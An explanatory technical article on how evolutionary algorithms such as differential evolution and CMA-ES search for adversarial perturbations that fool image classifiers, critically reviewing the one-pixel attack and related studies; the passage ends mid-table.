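# Evolutionary algorithms for generating adversarial perturbations against image classifiers

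## How an evolutionary search finds an adversarial image

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "horse" or "cat". An adversarial perturbation is a change to the picture, kept small by some measure, that makes the classifier give the wrong label. A person looking at a changed picture of a horse will usually still see a horse. Researchers make such pictures to find out how easily a model fails. One way to make them is with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries each of a set of candidate changes on the classifier and builds the next set from those that came closest to causing an error.

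### From a picture to an optimisation problem

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, use two standard datasets: CIFAR-10, whose colour pictures are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes, and ImageNet, whose pictures they crop to 224 by 224. Each pixel has three colour values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet picture is a list of 150,528. The classifier turns this list into a probability for each class and labels the picture with the most probable one. An attack therefore only has to make some other class more probable than the correct class.

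Here x is the original picture, c is its correct class, δ is the perturbation, and p_j(x + δ) is the probability of class j on the changed picture. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong label, so its natural objective is to make p_c(x + δ) small. A targeted attack seeks a label t chosen in advance, so its objective is to increase p_t(x + δ) until t is the most probable class. Targeted attacks are harder. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that an untargeted attack has more classes it can end in, and that an attacker can even carry one out by running several targeted attacks and keeping the result that changed the picture least.

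Either objective is trivial without a limit on δ, since pasting a cat over the horse would meet it. The founding formulation, which Szegedy and colleagues devised and Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, set out, asks for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to label(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^n

Here n is the length of the list, and the last condition keeps every number a legal pixel value. The alternative is to fix a size limit ε beforehand and look for the most damaging change inside it:

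minimise p_c(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^n

A targeted attack maximises p_t instead. Minimising the size of the perturbation gives a distance for each picture, while fixing a limit on its size gives an attack success rate, which is the share of attacked pictures for which the search meets its goal. Zarzecki and Arabas combine the two by maximising −log p_c(x + δ) − α‖δ‖₂² within a fixed limit, where α sets how heavily larger changes are penalised. They attack only pictures that the classifier already gets right, and a success rate should be calculated only over such pictures.

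Three measures of size recur. L0 is the number of changed entries, L2 the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ the largest change to any single entry. Take a grey picture of three pixels with values (0.30, 0.50, 0.80), and three possible changes to it:

| Change δ | L0 | L2 | L∞ | A limit that it just meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | L0 ≤ 1 |
| (0.20, −0.20, 0.10) | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | L2 ≤ 0.30 |
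| (0.10, −0.10, 0.10) | 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 | L∞ ≤ 0.10 |

The change that is smallest by L0 is the largest by both other measures, so a reported size means little unless the measure is stated. The numbers differ more for full images. Adding 0.1 to every entry of a CIFAR-10 image gives an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of about 5.5. Zarzecki and Arabas divide L2 by √n, which gives 0.1 for the same change. L0 is also ambiguous for colour images, because some papers count pixels and others count entries, and each colour pixel has three entries.

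The size of the perturbation limit can determine whether an attack succeeds. When Zarzecki and Arabas attacked a CIFAR-10 network, practically every optimiser they tried failed with an L∞ limit of 0.01. At 0.1 and 0.2, most methods changed the network's classification of the majority of pictures.

### Searching without gradients

A tester with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes with each pixel value. One gradient calculation shows which direction to change all 3,072 pixel values. A tester with black-box access has only the model's outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the model returns its class probabilities or similar confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, also called label-only, where it returns only the top label. NIST also notes that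 customers of a cloud-hosted model ordinarily have this kind of query access. A query is one evaluation of the classifier on one image, and it may cost money.

An evolutionary algorithm needs only one number for each candidate, its fitness, and no derivatives. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason the method suits black-box work. It adds that the method can handle discrete choices, such as which pixels to alter, where a usable gradient may not exist. In the score-based setting, the fitness comes directly from the class probabilities. A label alone gives much less information, because all the candidates that fail to change it look equally bad. The label-only attacks in the survey therefore compare candidates that already fool the model and rank them by how little they change the image.

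A search that follows a single candidate can also get stuck at a local optimum, a perturbation that no small adjustment improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Zarzecki and Arabas tried to show that attacks on classifiers have many local optima. They wrote a greedy attack that raises randomly chosen pixel values until the label flips, then lowers each raised value as far as possible without the label flipping back. When they repeated it on the same picture with different random seeds, it ended at different perturbations with different scores, which they took as evidence of many local optima. Their conclusion is plausible for a deep network, but this experiment does not establish it. The same procedure would also end at different perturbations on a linear classifier, where the smallest successful change is unique, because each run trims only the pixels it happened to raise.

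NIST lists several black-box alternatives to evolutionary search, including numerical estimates of the gradient, random walks, Bayesian optimisation, and attacks prepared on a different model and then transferred to the target. A tester who has the target's weights should normally use them in a white-box attack, because white-box attacks probe the worst case.

### The loop

Evolutionary algorithms differ in detail and share a common cycle, which Baia, in *One-for-Many*, a doctoral thesis on image attacks, and Dong and colleagues lay out in similar terms. The candidates held at one time form the population, and one round of scoring and replacing them is a generation. For an attack with an L∞ limit of ε:

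1. Query the classifier on the clean picture to check that it gives the right label. Then initialise the population with N random perturbations, every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Add each perturbation to the picture and query the classifier on the result.
3. Turn each output into a fitness, for instance p_c in an untargeted attack, where lower is better.
4. Select the candidates that will act as parents.
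5. Vary them to make new candidates, by mutation (random alteration), by crossover (combining parts of existing candidates), or by both.
6. Clip the new candidates: pull any entry beyond ±ε back to the nearest bound, then do the same for any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
7. Query and score the new candidates, decide which old and new ones make up the next population, and go back to selecting parents. Stop when a candidate meets the goal or the query budget runs out.

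Only the clipping step depends on how the size of the change is measured. For an L2 limit, the search can scale an oversized change down until it fits. For an L0 limit, the search usually stores each candidate as a short list of pixel positions and colours, so it cannot change more pixels than the limit allows.

If the search scores every candidate once, a run of G generations after the initial population takes N(G + 1) queries, plus one for the clean picture. Zarzecki and Arabas used populations of 500 for up to 500 iterations, or as many as 250,000 queries per run. Runs that succeed early use far fewer queries, so averages can be misleading. In one of their settings, with ε at 0.01, differential evolution succeeded on 2.6% of pictures, with an average of 1.0 query. That average covers only the successful runs, which all succeeded at once.

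### Three families of algorithm

A genetic algorithm chooses parents by fitness, crosses them and mutates the offspring. One-point crossover cuts two parents at the same place and joins the first part of one to the last part of the other, so (a₁, a₂, a₃) and (b₁, b₂, b₃) might give (a₁, b₂, b₃). Mutation then adds random noise to some of the offspring's entries. Crossover relies on useful parts of two perturbations staying useful when combined, which is not guaranteed for a neural network because the effect of one pixel depends on the others.

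Differential evolution gets its random steps from the population itself. Storn and Price (1997), in *Differential Evolution*, introduced it as a general method for continuous problems that asks little tuning of its user. For each member of the population the algorithm draws three others at random, all different, and forms

v = x_r1 + F(x_r2 − x_r3)

where the x's are now candidates, not pictures, and F is a fixed factor between 0 and 2. The parent and the three others must all be distinct, so the population needs at least four members. A crossover step may follow: each entry of the child comes from v with a set probability and otherwise from the parent, with at least one entry guaranteed to come from v. The child then replaces its parent if it scores better.

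The formula is appealing because nobody has to choose a step size. The steps depend on the differences between candidates, so they are large while the candidates are far apart and shrink as the candidates gather around a good solution. In high dimensions, however, the formula restricts the search. Every v is a combination of existing candidates, so 500 candidates can span at most 499 of the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet picture, and only crossover and clipping lead out of that subspace. The restriction hardly matters when there are only five numbers to find (the position and colour of one pixel).

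Evolution strategies keep a centre and a distribution around it. The algorithm samples candidates by adding Gaussian noise to the centre, scores them, and moves the centre toward the noise that did well. In the variant that Baia uses, with centre θ, noise vectors ε_1 to ε_n, noise scale σ, learning rate a, and fitness F_i for which higher is better, the update is

θ ← θ + a · (1/(nσ)) · Σ F_i ε_i

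The search weights each noise vector by its score and combines them, which gives a rough estimate of the gradient from queries alone. It does not use crossover.

A more elaborate version, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation), also reshapes the distribution, stretching it along directions that have produced better results. In *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019) start from a centre of zero change, sample perturbations, query the model with them, and use the best half to update both the centre and the matrix that records which entries should change together. They tested CMA-ES against a simple genetic algorithm and two other evolution strategies on small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They compared how closely the results resembled the originals, and report that CMA-ES did best. Their 100% success rate is uninformative because the search continued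 until it succeeded and the target was always the class the model already ranked second. A drawback of CMA-ES is the size of the matrix, which has 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and over 22 billion for an ImageNet one. Dong and colleagues list one attack that compresses the perturbation before searching and another that uses a less computationally demanding form of CMA-ES.

### Who survives

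The families also differ in how they keep candidates, though one can mix the rules freely.

Differential evolution uses child-against-parent selection, in which each new candidate competes only with its own parent. A weak candidate can survive for many generations if its children are even weaker. This slows the search a little and keeps the population spread out.

Elitism carries the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, so the best score never gets worse. Other rules determine which candidates fill the remaining places. Baia uses "elitist" more broadly, for any rule that picks the top scorers.

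Fitness-weighted sampling, or roulette-wheel selection, determines which candidates become parents. If higher fitness is better and all values are positive, each draw selects candidate i with probability f_i / Σf. Weak candidates are sometimes selected, which helps the search escape local optima, but the best candidate may be left out by chance. GenAttack, an early attack that uses a genetic algorithm, combines this rule with elitism.

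The last rule, written (μ + λ) in evolution strategies, pools μ parents with their λ children and keeps the best μ. It is the strictest of the four, and near-identical children of one good parent can take over the population. The opposite rule, (μ, λ), discards every parent, so the population may get worse temporarily, but the search can move more freely.

### One generation by hand

Suppose a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, assigns the three-pixel image (0.20, 0.50, 0.94) a 0.72 probability of being a cat. The attack is untargeted, with an L∞ limit of 0.10, and its fitness is the probability of cat, which the search minimizes. The label changes to dog when that probability falls below 0.50. The search uses differential evolution with F = 0.5 and, for simplicity, no crossover. All the scores in this example are invented.

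| Parent | Score | Recipe for the child | Child after clipping | Score | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.04, −0.06, 0.02) | 0.66 | C + 0.5(D − B) | (0.09, 0.01, −0.10) | 0.54 | child |
| B (−0.08, 0.02, 0.06) | 0.71 | C + 0.5(A − D) | (0.09, −0.09, 0.00) | 0.47 | child |
| C (0.06, −0.02, −0.04) | 0.58 | A + 0.5(B − D) | (0.01, −0.09, 0.06) | 0.60 | parent |
| D (−0.02, 0.08, −0.06) | 0.69 | A + 0.5(C − B) | (0.10, −0.08, −0.03) | 0.67 | child |

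For A's child, D − B is (0.06, 0.06, −0.12), and adding half of that to C gives (0.09, 0.01, −0.10). The first entry of D's child came out as 0.11, over the limit, so clipping reduced it to 0.10. The third entry of C's child came out as 0.08, which is within the limit but would have raised the pixel to 1.02, above the maximum of 1, so clipping reduced it to 0.06.

B's child scores 0.47, so the classifier now labels it a dog and the attack has succeeded. The search used nine queries, one for the clean picture, four for the parents and four for the children. A tester who queries the children one at a time, in the order of the table, can stop after the second, for a total of seven. If none had succeeded, the next generation would have required four more queries, since the survivors' scores are already known.

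Other selection rules would produce a different next generation from the same eight candidates. Pooling parents and children and keeping the four lowest scores leaves 0.47, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.60. This includes C's child, even though it scored worse than its parent, and excludes D's child, which scored better than its own. Elitism alone would guarantee a place only for C, the best parent. Fitness-weighted sampling could use one minus the probability of cat as the fitness, which gives the four parents 0.34, 0.29, 0.42 and 0.31. At each draw, C would then have a 31% chance of being picked and B, the worst parent, a 21% chance, both close to the 25% they would have if parents were picked at random. When scores are this close together, the rule barely favors the better candidates, so the user has to spread the scores out first.

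### From evolved pictures to evolved perturbations

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, the best-known early use of evolution against image classifiers, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved whole pictures rather than altering photographs. The pictures meant nothing to a person, but a network labelled them with near certainty. The targets were LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, and AlexNet, an ImageNet network. The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best picture found so far for each class. It mutates a randomly chosen picture, queries the network, and saves the result for every class in which it scores higher than the current best, so a single search covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

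In under 50 generations, every run against the digit network produced pictures that it classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The search was less successful against AlexNet when it mutated pixel values directly. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across classes was 21.59%, although pictures for 45 classes reached at least 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved small networks that compute a colour from each pixel's position, which favours symmetry and repetition. This raised the median to 88.11% in a quarter of the generations. Retraining the digit network with the fooling pictures as a separate class did not solve the problem, since the search still found new ones after many rounds.

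Yuan and colleagues class these pictures as false positives, meaning that the network detects an object where there is none. They are not adversarial perturbations, because there is no original image and no limit on the size of a perturbation. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) continues this line of work by evolving the inputs of an image generator, and reports success rates of up to 35% on handwritten digits and 75% on pictures of objects.

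From 2017, researchers also used evolutionary algorithms to find small changes to real photographs. The one-pixel attack (2017) used differential evolution, and GenAttack (2018) used a genetic algorithm. At first the work looked like a curiosity. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) put the one-pixel attack and the unrecognisable pictures in a section called "Other Attacks", for methods that fitted none of its classes. More attacks followed in the next few years, including the CMA-ES attack of Luo and colleagues and POBA-GA, a genetic algorithm that weighs the size of the change against its effect on the classifier.

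## Changing one or a few pixels with differential evolution

An attacker who may change only one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image chooses five numbers, two for the position and three for the colour, instead of 3,072. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) used differential evolution to choose them. The attack limits how many pixels change, but not how much their colour changes. On a colour scale from 0 to 255, successful attacks changed each channel of the pixel by 123 to 158 on average, depending on the network. Although the attack changes the fewest pixels possible, its L∞ change is very large, about half to three-fifths of the full range, whereas the L∞ attacks in the previous section worked within 0.1 or 0.2.

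Trying every possible one-pixel change is not feasible. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2023) counts 841,813,590,016 such changes for a 224 by 224 colour picture (50,176 positions times 16.8 million colours). The same calculation gives 17.2 billion for a CIFAR-10 picture. A coarser search is possible. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) notes that if each colour channel may only go fully up or fully down, an ImageNet picture has 8 × 224² = 401,408 options, and any search with a larger budget would do better to try them all. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 8,192 options, about a fifth of the number that Su and colleagues allowed their algorithm to try in a single run. A tester working with small pictures could therefore run the coarse search first, although it would miss any picture whose classification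 only an intermediate colour can change.

### The search step by step

A one-pixel candidate is a list of five numbers, (x, y, R, G, B). A candidate for several pixels joins one such list per pixel, so a three-pixel candidate has 15 numbers (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019) and a five-pixel candidate has 25.

Su and colleagues begin with 400 candidates, drawing positions uniformly over the picture and each colour value from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. About a third of the colour values fall below 0 or above 255 and need clipping, so the search starts with many channels fully off or fully on. In each generation, the algorithm makes one child per candidate, using the standard formula with F = 0.5 and no crossover. Each child competes with its own parent, as usual in differential evolution. A run lasts at most 100 generations, or about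 40,000 queries.

The fitness is the probability of a single class, so this is a score-based attack. In the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, it is the probability of the target class, and the search stops early once that exceeds 50%, since no other class can then be more probable. In the untargeted attack on an ImageNet network, it is the probability of the correct class, and the search stops once that falls below 5%. With 1,000 classes, a probability under 5% could still be the highest, so a final check compares the correct class with the most probable of the others. The label can also change long before the correct class falls to 5%, in which case the search keeps using queries on an image that the network already misclassifies.

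### One mutation, and a misprint

Suppose the three candidates that the algorithm draws are (10, 12, 200, 30, 40), (20, 8, 100, 90, 60) and (14, 16, 140, 70, 20). The child is

(10, 12, 200, 30, 40) + 0.5 [(20, 8, 100, 90, 60) − (14, 16, 140, 70, 20)]

The difference in the brackets is (6, −8, −40, 20, 40), and half of it is (3, −4, −20, 10, 20). Adding that to the first candidate gives (13, 8, 180, 40, 60). The child changes a pixel three columns and four rows away from the first candidate's, and its colour is slightly less red. Halving an odd difference between two positions would give a fractional coordinate, so an implementation also needs a rounding rule. The 2025 re-run of the attack, described below, stores positions as continuous numbers and rounds them down.

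The formula in the one-pixel paper has a plus sign inside the brackets where the standard formula has a minus. With the plus, the sum in brackets is (34, 24, 240, 160, 80), half of it is (17, 12, 120, 80, 40), and the child is (27, 24, 320, 110, 80). The red value of 320 is out of range, and the pixel has moved most of the way across the picture.

The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because a search that used it would hardly work. Positions on a 32-pixel side average 16.5, so the average first-generation child would land at 16.5 + 0.5 × 33 = 33, just outside the picture. The search also could not settle, because once the candidates have gathered at a good solution c, the misprinted formula returns 2c, where the correct one returns c. The same group's later study of five-pixel attacks repeats the plus sign, but its text describes adding a scaled difference. The 2018 survey *Adversarial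 Examples* also reproduces the plus. Anyone implementing the attack from these papers would do better to use the formula from Storn and Price.

### Success rates by dataset

Su and colleagues tested three mid-2010s convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images and AlexNet on ImageNet images. Success rates differed between two sets of CIFAR-10 test images, by a factor of two to three for untargeted attacks and roughly three to six for targeted attacks.

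| Pictures | Attack | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, including misclassified pictures | Untargeted | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% | – |
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, including misclassified pictures | Targeted | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% | – |
| Original CIFAR-10 test set, correctly classified only | Untargeted | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% | – |
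| Original CIFAR-10 test set, correctly classified only | Targeted | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% | – |
| ImageNet | Untargeted | – | – | – | 16.04% |

The figures in the first row are the best known, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how the images were chosen and labelled. The images came from a 300,000-image version of the test set on the machine learning competition site Kaggle. Su and colleagues noticed that this version included rotated, clipped and blurred copies, and some with bad pixels. They used 500 of its images per network, without removing those the network misclassified. They treated the network's own prediction as the correct label for every image, so an attack that moved a misclassified image to its true label would have counted as a success.

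Su and colleagues also derived the untargeted success rates on Kaggle pictures from targeted attacks. They ran nine on each picture, one toward each other class, and counted an untargeted success if any of the nine worked. Testing one picture could therefore take up to 360,000 queries.

Misclassified pictures seem to explain only part of the higher success rates on the Kaggle pictures. The networks had accuracies of 85% to 88%, so if that held for the Kaggle pictures, each network was wrong on about one in seven or eight. If the attack succeeded on all of those and did as well on the rest as on the original test set, the rates would be about 33%, 43% and 41%, which is 22 to 36 points below the reported ones. The nine attempts per picture do not explain the rest, because the same procedure on the original test set gave 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, close to the rates for the direct untargeted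 attack. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were more accurate and more confident on the cleaner original pictures, which makes an attack harder. They also altered two of the networks slightly between the tests, but the rate for VGG16, which they did not alter, also fell by half. The condition of the pictures seems to be the main cause.

For a robustness test, the rates to compare with are therefore 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. VGG16 resisted best on the Kaggle pictures, but the all-convolutional network did on the original ones. Su and colleagues overstate the result when they compare the original-test-set rates for Network in Network and VGG16 with those of other attacks and conclude that one pixel is enough for most natural images, since those rates are about a third. Random changes to single pixels also fooled the all-convolutional network on 49.70% of Kaggle pictures, so attacking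 many of those pictures took little searching.

The high figures have nevertheless spread. The paper's abstract gives 68.36% for CIFAR-10, the mean of the three Kaggle rates. Akhtar and Mian quote 70.97%, with an average confidence of 97.47% in the wrong label. These figures evidently come from an earlier version, since the current one gives 65% to 79% for those networks. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists differential evolution at 42–71% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet together, a range that excludes the AlexNet result and every result on correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures in the table above.

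The AlexNet figure is based on 150 pictures, with about 24 successes, which gives a 95% range of roughly 11% to 23%. *Consensus-based optimization* supports it with a re-run of differential evolution on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, which had the same budget of 40,000 queries and succeeded on 15.4%. The two studies differ much more in the number of queries used. The original average is 25,600, while successful runs in the repetition averaged 3,871, with a median of 785. The 5% stopping rule probably accounts for part of the difference.

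Two details of the ImageNet test limit how far its results apply to a deployed system. The average confidence in the wrong label was only 22.91%, because the search lowered the network's confidence in the correct class without favoring any particular alternative. Su and colleagues also resized each photograph to 227 by 227 pixels before attacking it, so they changed a pixel in the network's input, not in the original photograph. An attacker who can only submit the full-size photograph has no guarantee that a single altered pixel will survive the resizing.

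The overall rate also doesn't show how much results differed between classes. On the Kaggle pictures, the attack could easily get cats classified as dogs, but hardly ever as automobiles. Results were usually similar in both directions between two classes. There were exceptions, such as in the original test set, where ships were often classified as airplanes but airplanes were seldom classified as ships. For one picture of a dog, changing a single pixel could produce any of the nine other classes.

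### Three and five pixels

Allowing more pixels helps, but the paper's results do not show by how much. On Kaggle images, Su and colleagues report success rates of 86.53% untargeted and 40.57% targeted for three pixels, and 86.34% and 44.00% for five. According to the text, both experiments attacked the all-convolutional network, but according to the caption of the results table, the five-pixel attack was on Network in Network.

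The rates of 68.71%, 86.53% and 86.34% for one, three and five pixels suggest that a third pixel helps a great deal and two more add nothing, if the text is right. If the caption is right, the last two figures concern different networks and cannot be compared. The small drop between them does not show which is right. On a single network the true rate cannot fall, because every three-pixel solution is also a five-pixel solution with two pixels left alone, but the search has to find 25 numbers instead of 15 and may miss solutions within the same budget. The drop of 0.19 points is also only about one picture in 500. The comparison between one and three pixels is safer, since both text and caption place it on the all-convolutional network, where the targeted rate doubled from 19.82% to 40.57%.

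### Tuning the search on five pixels

The one-pixel attack used a single version of differential evolution. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, varied its settings on untargeted five-pixel attacks. They also added the size of the colour change to the fitness, which the search minimises:

fitness = 0.25 P + 0.75 C, with C = (R + G + B)/256

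Here P is the probability of the label the network originally gave, and R, G and B are the average changes to the three colour channels of the altered pixels.

The weights limit how much the attack can change the pixels. An unchanged picture has C = 0 and scores at most 0.25, so any candidate with C above one third scores worse than no change, even if it brings P down to zero. One third corresponds to about 28 colour steps per channel. This limit makes the perturbations much fainter than in the one-pixel attack, with average changes of at most 25.71 steps rather than 123 or more. A failed run shows only that the search found no successful change using this fitness function, and a five-pixel change that fools the network may still exist.

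The stopping rule ends a run early only if a candidate scores below 0.007, which requires an average change of less than one colour step even when P is zero. This strict threshold explains why Su and colleagues found that all variants used the full 40,000 queries on average.

On the all-convolutional network, raising F from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the success rate from 70.63% to 72.00%, a gain of about seven of the 500 pictures, and raised the average colour change from 20.32 to 25.71. Two crossover settings controlled how often the child reverted to its parent's positions or colours, and nine combinations of them gave success rates between 70.86% and 72.29%. These differences are too small to rank the settings, so crossover seems to have made no practical difference. Su and colleagues suggest that this is because a position and a colour work only together. A colour that flips the label at one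 pixel may do nothing at another, so swapping the parts of two good candidates rarely makes another good one.

They then ran two settings with little crossover on four networks:

| Network | Success, F = 0.5 | Average change, F = 0.5 | Success, F = 0.1 | Average change, F = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 72.29% | 24.64 | 71.86% | 20.44 |
| Network in Network | 78.24% | 18.99 | 77.64% | 14.76 |
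| VGG16 | 61.28% | 24.62 | 56.49% | 22.98 |
| AlexNet | 26.69% | 6.19 | 31.87% | 2.36 |

The group later lowered the 78.24% figure to 72.30%. The smaller F gave fainter changes on all four networks. With it, the success rate fell by less than one percentage point on the first two networks and by nearly five on VGG16, but rose by five on AlexNet, where the sample was 250 images. Testers therefore have a reason to choose the smaller F if they care about visibility, but no clear reason if they care only about success.

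These rates share a weakness with the Kaggle results. Su and colleagues count any change from the predicted label as a success, but they acknowledge that the prediction may already be wrong and don't describe excluding misclassified images. This appears to affect the AlexNet row, where an average change of 2.36 colour steps in five pixels changed the predicted label of nearly a third of the images, with an average confidence of 14.88% in the new label. Those images must have been close to a boundary between classes before the attack.

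### How one pixel reaches the output

It is not obvious why one pixel in 1,024 should matter to a network that looks at the whole picture. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, followed the change through the network. A convolutional network passes a picture through many layers of small filters. Each filter slides across its input and produces a feature map, a grid of responses. Vargas and Su computed the feature maps for the original and the attacked picture and subtracted one from the other. For layer i with filters k, their propagation map is

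PM_i = max_k (FM_{i,k} − FM_{i,k}^adv)

so each point of the map holds the largest difference that any filter shows there. A second version averages over the filters instead.

On ResNet, a deep network, the difference began as a small spot and spread from layer to layer. In one successful attack it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last feature map. Some spreading is inevitable because each layer combines neighbouring values. More surprisingly, the change stayed strong, with differences close to the largest values in the original feature map.

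The difference spreads just as far in many failed attacks as in successful ones, so spreading does not explain why an attack succeeds. In one failure the difference had almost vanished by the last layer. In another it was at least as strong as in the successful case and cut the network's confidence from 99% to 52%. In a third it spread in a similar way but lowered the network's confidence only from 100% to 99%. Vargas and Su averaged the maps of 318 successful and 682 failed attacks and found them very similar, except that the failed attacks tended to lie farther from the centre of the picture. The maps show that one pixel can influence the whole network, but whether this changes the label depends on the picture and the pixel's position.

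The second experiment directly tested whether the pixel's position mattered. Vargas and Su attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and counted only successes on those that the network had classified correctly. For each success, they moved the colour change to another pixel without a new search.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack | 59% | 33% |
| Same change on a random adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
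| Same change on a random pixel anywhere | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The last two rows give shares of the successful attacks, 2,934 on LeNet and 1,638 on ResNet. A neighbouring pixel was thus seven to ten times as likely to work as a random one. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak point is a receptive field, the patch of the picture that feeds one unit of the network. This is plausible because, with a three-by-three filter, each pixel influences nine responses in the next layer, and a pixel directly beside it influences six of the same nine, though with different weights.

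Their stronger claim, that neighbouring pixels are equally vulnerable, does not follow from the table, since about two thirds of the attacks failed after a shift of one pixel. The results could also have a simpler explanation. Adjacent pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours and belong to the same object, so the same change produces a similar picture. A test on networks with filters of different sizes could distinguish the two explanations. Vargas and Su also propose, but do not test, that the altered pixel draws the network's attention away from the object.

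Once a search has found a promising pixel, it should therefore try the pixels around it. Differential evolution does this late in a run, when the differences between candidates are small.

### Adaptive versions and newer optimisers

With a fixed F, the search cannot be wide at first and finer later. *Image Adversarial Example Generation Method Based on Adaptive Parameter Adjustable Differential Evolution* (Lin and colleagues, 2023) lets the settings change during the run. It keeps the population of 400 and the limit of 100 generations, but spreads the initial candidates more evenly over the possible positions and colours.

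Each candidate gets its own F, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a mean that starts at 1. After each generation, the algorithm moves this mean toward the average of the F values that produced children fitter than their parents, while another term lowers it as the run proceeds. The algorithm calculates the average as ΣF²/ΣF, which gives more weight to larger values. For 0.4 and 0.8, the result is 0.67, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.60.

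The mutation itself also changes. The algorithm makes two trial candidates, v′ by the standard formula and v″ starting from the best candidate found so far:

v″ = x_best + F(x_r4 − x_r5)

In generation g of G, the method combines the standard trial v′ and the second trial v″ as (1 − g/G) v′ + (g/G) v″. The standard trial has a weight of three quarters in generation 25 of 100 and zero in the last generation. This is a reasonable compromise for colours but less natural for positions, because the average of a pixel near the left edge and one near the right edge can be a pixel in the middle, which was in neither trial.

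Lin and colleagues bring back crossover and present its absence as a defect of the one-pixel attack. Their initial crossover probability of 0.9 and the five-pixel study's preferred setting of 0.1 both keep about nine tenths of the new material, because the two studies define the probability in opposite ways. Lin and colleagues define it as the chance that each entry comes from the mutated candidate, whereas in the five-pixel study it is the chance that the child takes back a part of its parent. Lin and colleagues' search is also adaptive, and keeps more of the parent as the run goes on.

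The results count only pictures that the networks classified correctly:

| Pictures and network | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 40% | 71% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 44% | 75% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 52% | 77% | 84% |
| Handwritten digits, ResNet | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Handwritten digits, Network in Network | 4% | 26% | 51% |
| Handwritten digits, VGG16 | 10% | 37% | 56% |

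These figures compare one, three and five pixels on the same network, which those in the original paper do not, and the success rate rises with the number of pixels. Targeted attacks on ResNet for CIFAR-10 succeeded in 16.67% of cases with one pixel, 40% with three and 52.22% with five. Changing a single pixel has little effect on the greyscale digit images, where the search can choose only a position and a brightness.

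The evidence that the adaptation helps is weaker than it appears from the table. The untargeted rates are all whole percentages, which is consistent with a sample of 100 pictures per network. Nearly all the targeted rates are exact multiples of one in 90, which is consistent with ten pictures attacked toward nine targets each. If the samples were that small, the 40% on ResNet has a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 50%. That interval includes the 33% that Vargas and Su reached on a ResNet with ordinary differential evolution and 5,000 pictures. Lin and colleagues report larger gains on harder tasks, about 30 percentage points for targeted five-pixel attacks on ResNet, and some improvement is more credible there.

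Lin and colleagues' comparison with other optimisers is mixed. On ResNet, an earlier adaptive variant called JADE scores 32.5% for one pixel, behind their 40%, but 77.5% for three pixels, ahead of their 71%. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that reshapes its sampling distribution, scores 12%, 52% and 73% for one, three and five pixels. It trails their method badly for one pixel, where the search has five numbers to find, and much less for five pixels, where it has 25. The networks share a design and a dataset but may not have been the same trained models, so gaps of a few points mean little. Their adaptive method does more computation per candidate than the original, as they acknowledge, although it makes the same number of queries per generation.

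Researchers have also recently tried to find the important pixels before choosing their colours. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* lists one such hybrid, CriPI, with 83% success for five pixels at about one minute per picture. This success rate matches that of the adaptive method on CIFAR-10. However, the running time depends on the hardware and does not show how many queries the attack needs.

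*Consensus-based optimization* provides the best recent comparison on larger pictures, testing differential evolution and four alternatives in the same set-up on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Consensus-based optimisation pulls its candidates toward a weighted average that favours the best of them, and adds noise that shrinks as they move closer together. The (1+1) strategy keeps one candidate and makes one random change at a time, usually small and occasionally very large. The other two, an evolution strategy like the one in the previous section and consensus hopping, estimate a gradient from random samples and differ mainly in how they weight those samples.

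| One-pixel attack, untargeted | InceptionV3 | VGG16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
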